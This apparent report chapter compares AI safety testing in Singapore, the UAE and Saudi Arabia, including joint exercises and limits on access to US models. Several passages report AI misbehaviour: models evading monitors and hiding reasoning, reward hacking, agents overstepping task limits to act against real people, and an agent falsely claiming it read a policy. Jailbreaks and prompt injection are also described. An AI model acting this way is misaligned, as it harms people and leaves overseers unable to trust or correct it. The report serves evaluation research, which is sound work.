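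The mandate mixes research with promotion. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the institute's job is to drive the country's AI evaluation and testing and to fill gaps in the science of AI safety. Its host, the Digital Trust Centre, also aims to train specialists, help industry go digital and strengthen Singapore's position as a trusted digital hub. These aims are usually compatible, but they would conflict if the institute found a serious flaw in a product from a company that Singapore had worked hard to attract.

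Hosting the institute at a university has advantages for a small country. NTU ranks ninth in the world for highly cited safety articles in the Research Almanac, so the institute began near people who already published in the field. Professors there can train doctoral students, which AISI can't do by itself. It also makes sense for academics at NTU to do the research while IMDA deals with companies. But routine testing is a large part of an evaluator's job, and professors get more credit for developing a new method than for testing another model with an old one.

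One of the institute's papers suggests that it is choosing its own problems. The paper, published in 2026, gives guidance on testing AI systems rather than models. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a model, the bank's documents, some filters and perhaps a tool for looking up accounts. Even if the model behaves well by itself, the chatbot might reveal one customer's balance to another because the tool doesn't check who is asking. The guidance covers identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic test environment, collecting representative cases and choosing measures of both the result and how the system reached it. It recommends scoring the answers with a combination of fixed rules, AI judges and people.

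Testing deployed systems suits a country that mostly uses other countries' models, because testers need the cooperation of the company using the model, such as a bank in Singapore, more than that of the laboratory in California that built it. However, this kind of testing finds faults in one product and may reveal little about how the underlying model could help a determined attacker.

### Singapore's public testing tools

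IMDA started making testing tools before it had a safety institute. In 2022 it launched A.I. Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies could use to check their AI systems against principles such as fairness and explainability. The original software suited conventional models, such as those that sort loan applications or recognise images. Project Moonshot, a free toolkit released in 2024, runs benchmarks and red-teaming on language models.

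In late 2024, IMDA also ran a red-teaming exercise on content safety with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that had experience of running such events. Participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models. As with MBZUAI's Arabic dataset, the knowledge of local stereotypes came from the region.

Most recently, in October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step method that begins with identifying risks and designing tests.

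On the same day, IMDA announced a scheme to accredit private companies that test AI, which AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists among three new initiatives. Accreditation may do more for Singapore's capacity than the kit, because IMDA or the institute will need staff who can tell a thorough test from a careless one. A market for testing would also give safety specialists a reason to stay in the country. However, foreign firms could win most of the accreditations, and a company that pays for its own test has an incentive to seek a favourable result.

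Singapore has also signed agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic to work on model testing. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports the Microsoft agreement.

Singapore's public work is strongest on testing the products that companies deploy. It is weaker on dangerous-capability evaluation, for which AISI recruited its biologists and hackers, and on alignment research. Singapore has good universities and the money to do both, so it may have chosen to concentrate on what local businesses need.

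### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution to safety research is the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities agreed on by scientists from several countries, including the United States and China. The government brought them together in April 2025, during a large machine-learning conference in the city. A second edition followed in 2026.

The first edition divides technical safety research into three areas, matching stages in a model's life. Risk assessment measures what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. Development covers specifying what the system should do, training it to do that and checking the result. Control covers monitoring the system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. With a new coding agent, for example, researchers would measure whether it can break into networks, train it to stay within its instructions, and then monitor whether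 it does. The areas back each other up, so monitoring might catch an agent whose training had failed.

The text doesn't oblige anyone to fund or do any of this research. It also draws mostly on visitors' knowledge, since the countries with the largest laboratories supply much of the expertise. But local researchers help write the text as well as host the meetings. Mohan Kankanhalli, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, is the second-named author of the 2026 edition. The meetings also bring Chinese and American researchers together at a time when governments make this difficult. A small country on good terms with both sides can host such meetings without having a frontier model.

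Singapore's own tools fall mainly under risk assessment, and its agent kit touches on control. The 2026 edition lists a gap in multilingual safety tests, and filling it would be a natural project for Singapore because its red-teaming exercise already covered several Southeast Asian languages. If Singapore solved a problem on its own list and other countries adopted the method, that would show it can do research as well as convene researchers.

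### Proposals in the UAE

The UAE seems to have no AI safety institute, only proposals for one. The international network of such institutes has ten members, including Kenya but not the UAE. The New York Times also leaves the UAE out of a list of countries with institutes like Britain's.

The most developed proposal is *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), from the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a public policy school in Dubai. It calls for an institute to work on advanced AI security research, verification methods and international coordination. It identifies three advantages the UAE would bring: experience in cybersecurity, good relations with competing AI powers, and the scale of its state investment in AI.

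Those advantages would help with money and diplomacy, and the cybersecurity staff could learn to test models for hacking skills. But none of them provides people who have evaluated a model for biological risk or studied whether it deceives its users. Britain's experience suggests hiring such people first.

MBRSG also bases its case partly on the UAE's AI agreement with the United States, which includes binding commitments to prevent the diversion of technology. Such commitments concern who gets American chips, and a country could meet them without testing any AI models. An institute that started from these commitments might therefore spend its early years on export compliance.

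G42 and Microsoft launched the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi with support from MBZUAI. The foundation promotes standards and good practice for responsible AI in the Middle East and the global South, and supports research. This work is useful, but the foundation is not a government evaluator or a substitute for one, since its backers build or sell the systems that an evaluator would have to judge.

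A UAE institute could begin work without anyone's permission, because the parameters of K2-Horizon, Falcon and the leading Chinese models are public. Its staff could retrain copies to remove the refusals and then measure what the models could do without them, which would fill the biggest gap in IFM's published tests. A team of 20 on AISI's top salary would cost £2.9 million a year before pensions and computing. Finding 20 qualified people would be harder than funding them, but the institute could start with a few experienced recruits and pair them with Emirati engineers, as FANR did.

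### Saudi Arabia's ethics centre

The International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) is a Saudi public body based in Riyadh and sponsored by UNESCO. The Saudi cabinet approved its statute on 4 August 2026, giving it a legal and regulatory framework, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026).

ICAIRE is best understood as an ethics and policy centre. UNESCO's work on AI grew out of its 2021 recommendation on ethics, in which it asks governments to protect human rights and assess AI's effects on society. A centre with that background can help ministries write policies and train officials. There is no sign that ICAIRE tests models for dangerous capabilities or has the engineers to do so.

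The statute could still matter later, because a body with legal standing can hire staff and sign agreements. Pritchett and colleagues' warning about premature load bearing applies here, because other governments might take ICAIRE for the Saudi equivalent of AISI and expect it to vouch for HUMAIN's models. To evaluate those models, ICAIRE would need more distance from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, which originally developed HUMAIN's ALLaM model and, according to its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, works closely with ICAIRE.

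### Why the target moves

A hub that copied AISI as it was in 2024 would already be out of date. Much of what has changed since then concerns monitoring, in which one AI model watches another as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can detect it doing something undesirable. The monitor may read the agent's actions (such as the commands it types), the reasoning it writes before acting, or both.

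Written reasoning makes the monitor's job much easier. An agent that breaks a database might then try to delete the log, which may look like ordinary tidying. If the agent has written that deleting the log will hide the mistake, the monitor can block the command.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that AISI told to escape from weak simulated enclosures also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. AISI had predicted in May that oversight would erode, but Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties it depends on were weakening faster than expected.

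The new hubs' tests depend on the same properties. IFM's audit of reward hacking caught an agent that wrote "Jackpot!" when it found the official solution. A later model might take the same shortcut without comment, and the judge would have to recognise it from the commands alone. IFM could run the same audit on both models, get a lower count for the second and wrongly conclude that it cheats less. To avoid that mistake, someone in Abu Dhabi would have to know that the method had become less reliable, which they wouldn't learn by copying the software.

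Testing has also become more dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reconsidered their design. The national cybersecurity centre helped, and most testing could resume by the end of September. An institute with ten staff and no such partner could find the same tests too dangerous to run.

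The models that hubs build and copy are getting closer to the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models from China matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Hubs therefore have less time to learn from foreign tests of a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

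AISI also warned in October 2026 that risks now appear during a model's development, so a test just before release may come too late. This could favor hubs that build their own models. British testers have to rely on American companies to show them how a model developed, but a UAE institute could examine the copies of K2-Horizon that IFM released from every stage of training.

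## Joint testing between institutes and access to foreign models

If a new UAE institute tested K2-Horizon alone, it could not easily tell if it had run a test badly. Testers from nine countries and the European Union can check one another's results through an international network, which ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. Those exercises mostly used models that anyone could download. An institute outside the United States needs an American company's consent to test the strongest models before their release, and in 2026 the American government began to intervene as well.

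### The network and its members

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the joint exercises quite well, because they have dealt more with how to test models than with whether any particular model is safe.

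The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and China don't belong to it. Kenya is a member, so a country doesn't need a frontier model to join, but it does need a body that can take part.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and read transcripts for mistakes even when money is short. They should also consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures. The members did not settle how much to publish when the details could help an attacker. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods, with exceptions for material such as biological test questions and successful jailbreaks.

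In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which includes advice on getting a model to perform as well as it can. Anyone in Abu Dhabi can read the guidance, but the joint exercises are harder to replace because they let testers find their own mistakes.

### The three exercises

| | Pilot | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Presented in February 2025 | July 2025 |
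| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), Britain (cyberattacks) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each half |
| Languages | Fourteen, in one of three tests | Ten | Nine, for data leaks and fraud |
| Material | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on leaks and fraud, and 119 hacking tasks |

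The pilot deliberately used easy public tests so that differences between the institutes would stand out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 percent, while the British and American institutes got 94.8 and 96.4. The three teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how each team's software picked out the model's answers and how much room it gave the model to reason, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. The first score was believable, so Singapore's testers might well have kept it if two other teams hadn't run the same test.

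A reading test produced a wider spread, with scores of 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. This time no team had made an error, but the American team had spent longer improving its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason before answering. An institute with less time or experience will tend to get lower scores and so underestimate what a model can do.

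Singapore's institute ran the multilingual test in all ten languages on Moonshot, IMDA's free testing software. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report that human markers found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

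The results don't show which model was safer, because the institutes named the two models but didn't say which scores belonged to which model. Withholding this probably makes cooperation easier, especially when a member's own companies build some of the models, but a bank choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 can't use the results.

The exercise showed why a tester needs local knowledge as well as a translator. Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts for speakers from Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the request was harmless in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016. An AI judge also marked the answers, and its marks differed from the human markers' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Its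 most common mistake was to accept a harmful answer that began with a warning.

### Who supplied what in the agent test

The third exercise shows most clearly how the members divide the work. In its first half, an agent might have to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it. In other tasks, the agent was asked to do something plainly criminal, or had to read a document that contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The agents used simulated tools, so nothing they did affected real people.

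Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the contributions:

| Contribution | Member |
|---|---|
| Leak and fraud tests: leadership, Moonshot software, test runs and marking guides | Singapore |
| Tasks drawn from AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on agents | France |
| Ten new fraud tasks, with the tools to run them | Kenya |
| Translation and human marking | All participants, with one to three languages each to mark |
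| Extra runs with other settings and model sizes | South Korea |
| An extra run with new instructions for the AI judge | France |
| Hacking tests: leadership and Inspect software | Britain |
| Hacking tests: code for the harder tasks | United States, which was not a named participant |
| Hacking tests: test runs | Britain, the EU and Australia |
| Hacking tests: help with analysis | Kenya, Canada and South Korea |

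Translating the tasks was difficult because the tools were code. If a translator changed a person's name in a task, somebody had to change it in the tool as well, or the agent would search for someone who didn't exist. Some of these mismatches weren't fixed, and the agent failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

The first model behaved acceptably in about 46 percent of tasks on average, and the second in about 23 percent. Those figures are low partly because an agent could also fail a harmless task by misusing its tools, so they measure both safety and competence. The human markers disagreed with one AI judge on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and with the other on 23 to 41 percent, depending on the language. Some agents began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question. The human markers counted this as a failure, but an AI judge sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

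Some agents also recognised that the situation was artificial. One created a false identity for an American social security application, then said the details were "for a fictional character". It is hard to know whether that agent would have refused a real criminal.

In the hacking half, the testers gave each model ten attempts at each task. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not on others, so a team that tried each task once could have misjudged what the model could do. The other model reached its text limit on about 81 percent of the harder tasks it failed. Doubling the limit hardly helped, which suggests that the model was no longer making progress. A new evaluator could easily have paid for the longer runs and learned very little.

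Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, but Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests. The smaller members that helped analyse those results got useful practice in reading transcripts, but this is still less than running a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### Whether smaller members can now test without the larger ones

Singapore's and South Korea's institutes applied lessons from the network exercise in a later test of whether agents leak private data during ordinary office work, such as preparing for a new employee or handling a refund. The earlier exercise had mixed safety with competence, so the institutes scored the two separately. Because agents had noticed obvious fakes such as "bob@example.com", the institutes also built copies of real software, filled them with realistic data and had another model play the user.

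The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the results of 660 test runs by two institutes. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran eleven tasks ten times with each of three models.

| Runs in which the agent was fully correct and fully safe | Singapore's version | South Korea's version |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39% | 8% |
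| Model B | 14% | 3% |
| Model C | 2% | 0% |

The two versions ranked the models in the same order but gave them very different scores. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in setup and in the software that ran the agents. A customer who saw only Singapore's score for Model A would be much more willing to use the model than one who saw only South Korea's.

Model C shows how a poor agent can look safe. In South Korea's version, it failed so early that 82 percent of the safety checks never applied. It passed about 60 percent of the rest, about the same as Model B, although it had done hardly any work that could leak data. The institutes had planned for this and recorded how often a check didn't apply. They also read some of the transcripts, including one in which an agent failed to open a company's data-sharing policy, reported that it had read it, and then followed a policy it had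 invented.

The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), lists four authors from each institute and none from Britain or the United States. This is good evidence that both institutes can now find a weakness in a borrowed method and design a better one. The first results came out about 14 months after Singapore's faulty mathematics score. That speed is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's argument, because Singapore had been building testing tools since 2022 and its institute is based in a strong research university.

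American companies also follow Singapore's work. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, cites both the multilingual exercise and IMDA's earlier red-teaming event. In that event, over 350 participants got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. The brief concerns tests for weapons and cyber risks, so Singapore's methods may be used in a kind of evaluation that Singapore doesn't yet lead.

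The case for Kenya is weaker. Its institute wrote new tasks, which takes more skill than translating existing ones, but it is unclear whether the institute has since run a test of its own.

### What the Gulf misses

Neither of the 2025 exercises included Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The members chose languages their own staff spoke fluently, including Farsi and Telugu. By then, MBZUAI had published its 5,799 Arabic safety questions.

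The UAE would therefore have something to trade, as Collins's laser builders had to, and in return other teams would check its work. IFM ran all the published K2 safety tests itself, so they could still contain a mistake like Singapore's. Because K2-Horizon is public, Singapore's institute could repeat the tests without asking permission. A joint test in Arabic would suit both sides. South Korea and Singapore worked as a pair, so a Gulf institute could also work with one partner without waiting to join the network.

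### What testers need to see

The joint exercises needed little help from the companies that built the models. Pre-deployment access, which lets an outside body test a model before its release, is harder to get, and its value depends on what the company provides. A tester limited to the chat window that customers use can find jailbreaks but will miss many other problems.

| What a tester needs | Why | Whether K2-Horizon's release provides it |
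|---|---|---|
| Early versions | To find dangers that appear during development, while there is time to fix them | Yes, although only after release |
| A version without safeguards | To measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Testers can make one by retraining a copy |
| The model's full reasoning | To catch plans that its actions don't reveal | Yes |
| Internal documents | To learn how the company trained and monitored the model, and what went wrong | Only what IFM chose to publish |

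All four institutes depend on the company for access to a closed model. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that covered major models before and after release. Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Japan and Singapore also have agreements with Anthropic, but an agreement to cooperate on testing doesn't necessarily cover unreleased models.

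Singapore has also tested AI agents with Google. For four months from August 2025, government agencies tried agents on public-sector jobs, including software quality checks, in a controlled setting (Fintech News Singapore, *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains But Also Significant Risks*). This is a good way to learn how agents fail in an office, but it gives Singapore no say over which models Google releases.

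### Access to the strongest models in 2026

Britain had the best access of any foreign government at the start of the year. Its institute could test Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when the company gave the model to a few partners in April. The EU had to negotiate for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

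The EU lost that access within days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls extending export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (Malay Mail, 2026). The company suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the restrictions.

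The order lasted less than three weeks, but its terms matter for any country that hopes to learn from American labs. It applied to foreigners wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. An Emirati researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco would have lost access to the models, as would officials in Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at first, reportedly because the US government asked it to. IFM later used one of these models, GPT-5.6 Terra, to judge the answers in its chat test of K2-Horizon. If the limits had lasted, IFM would have needed another judge.

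Britain lost some of its access as well. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American organisations did get it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. A British government spokesperson replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before. At that point, the two cases may have differed only because the companies made different choices.

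Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that by 25 September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers saw them, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

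Britain's institute could still test a model after a review in Washington, but each week spent waiting leaves less time to fix a fault before release. Foreign testers also cannot easily plan around the American process. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it or say how it would measure the models.

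Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, calls Britain's earlier access "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of their government. That seems fair, because Britain had more than 100 technical staff, a record of finding serious flaws and three years of working with the companies, but none of this gave it a right to test Mythos 5.1. Companies have more reason to invite skilled testers, so a new hub with less skill than Britain should expect fewer invitations.

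### What hosting computing power buys

The UAE, unlike Britain, is building a very large site for American companies' AI chips. The planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is part of a partnership announced in May 2025, and its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. If computing power and money could secure a right to test American models, the UAE would be well placed to have one.

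The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists what the country has received. Deliveries of advanced Nvidia chips had begun by May 2026. In July the United States moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries, known as A:5, which lets its government and approved companies import some controlled goods without a licence. The embassy doesn't list any right to test the models that run on the campus. The page advertises the partnership's benefits, so it would probably mention such a right if the UAE had one.

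The security terms mostly protect American technology. Microsoft's April 2024 deal to invest $1.5 billion in G42 came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which the two companies developed in close consultation with both governments. According to the embassy, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Only the responsible AI standards might involve safety testing, and requiring G42 to meet them would not by itself let the UAE inspect a model made by Microsoft or OpenAI.

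G42 is also piloting a system that gives American officials a live view of how it uses American chips in the UAE. Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary of state, described the arrangement as voluntary. The system tracks every job on the chips so that officials can check that no banned person or company is using them. It can't show whether a model running on the chips would help someone make a pathogen.

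A:5 status, which Britain has, would probably not have protected the UAE from an order like the one in June, because that order covered foreigners everywhere.

Hosting does help safety work indirectly in two ways. A country with plenty of chips can retrain open models and run thousands of agent tests, if it reserves some chips for this. Its people can also learn from working with experienced Americans. In July 2026 the UAE and the American military command for the region set up a joint AI task force in Abu Dhabi, with specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity from both countries. The task force does military work and doesn't test models for danger, but Emiratis who spend a year on it could learn skills needed for cyber evaluations.

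The UAE could also ask for a safety test as a condition of running a new model on the campus, or for Emirati staff to join tests that American officials already run. The second request would be easier to grant, and the staff would learn more from it.

### A legal right to test

The EU no longer depends entirely on invitations. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission's AI Office also has some testing experience, as one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in the network's third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

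These powers might not have preserved the EU's access to Mythos in June. If American law forbids a company to share a model with foreigners, European law can't make the sharing legal in the United States. The Commission could respond by keeping the model off the European market, which would pressure the company but wouldn't produce a test result. That pressure would also be weaker if the developer gave the model only to a few American partners, since it may have no European sales to lose.

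Singapore and the UAE could pass similar laws, but their markets are much smaller, and a developer might leave rather than hand over an unreleased model. A law would work better on developers that can't leave. For example, the UAE could require G42, TII and MBZUAI to submit their models to a public tester before release, without needing any foreign government's agreement.

Even a company that cooperates decides much of what outsiders learn. Despite their access, Britain's testers don't learn how the companies train their best models. An official in Abu Dhabi or Singapore who had only a company's public safety report would learn even less and couldn't tell what the company had left out.
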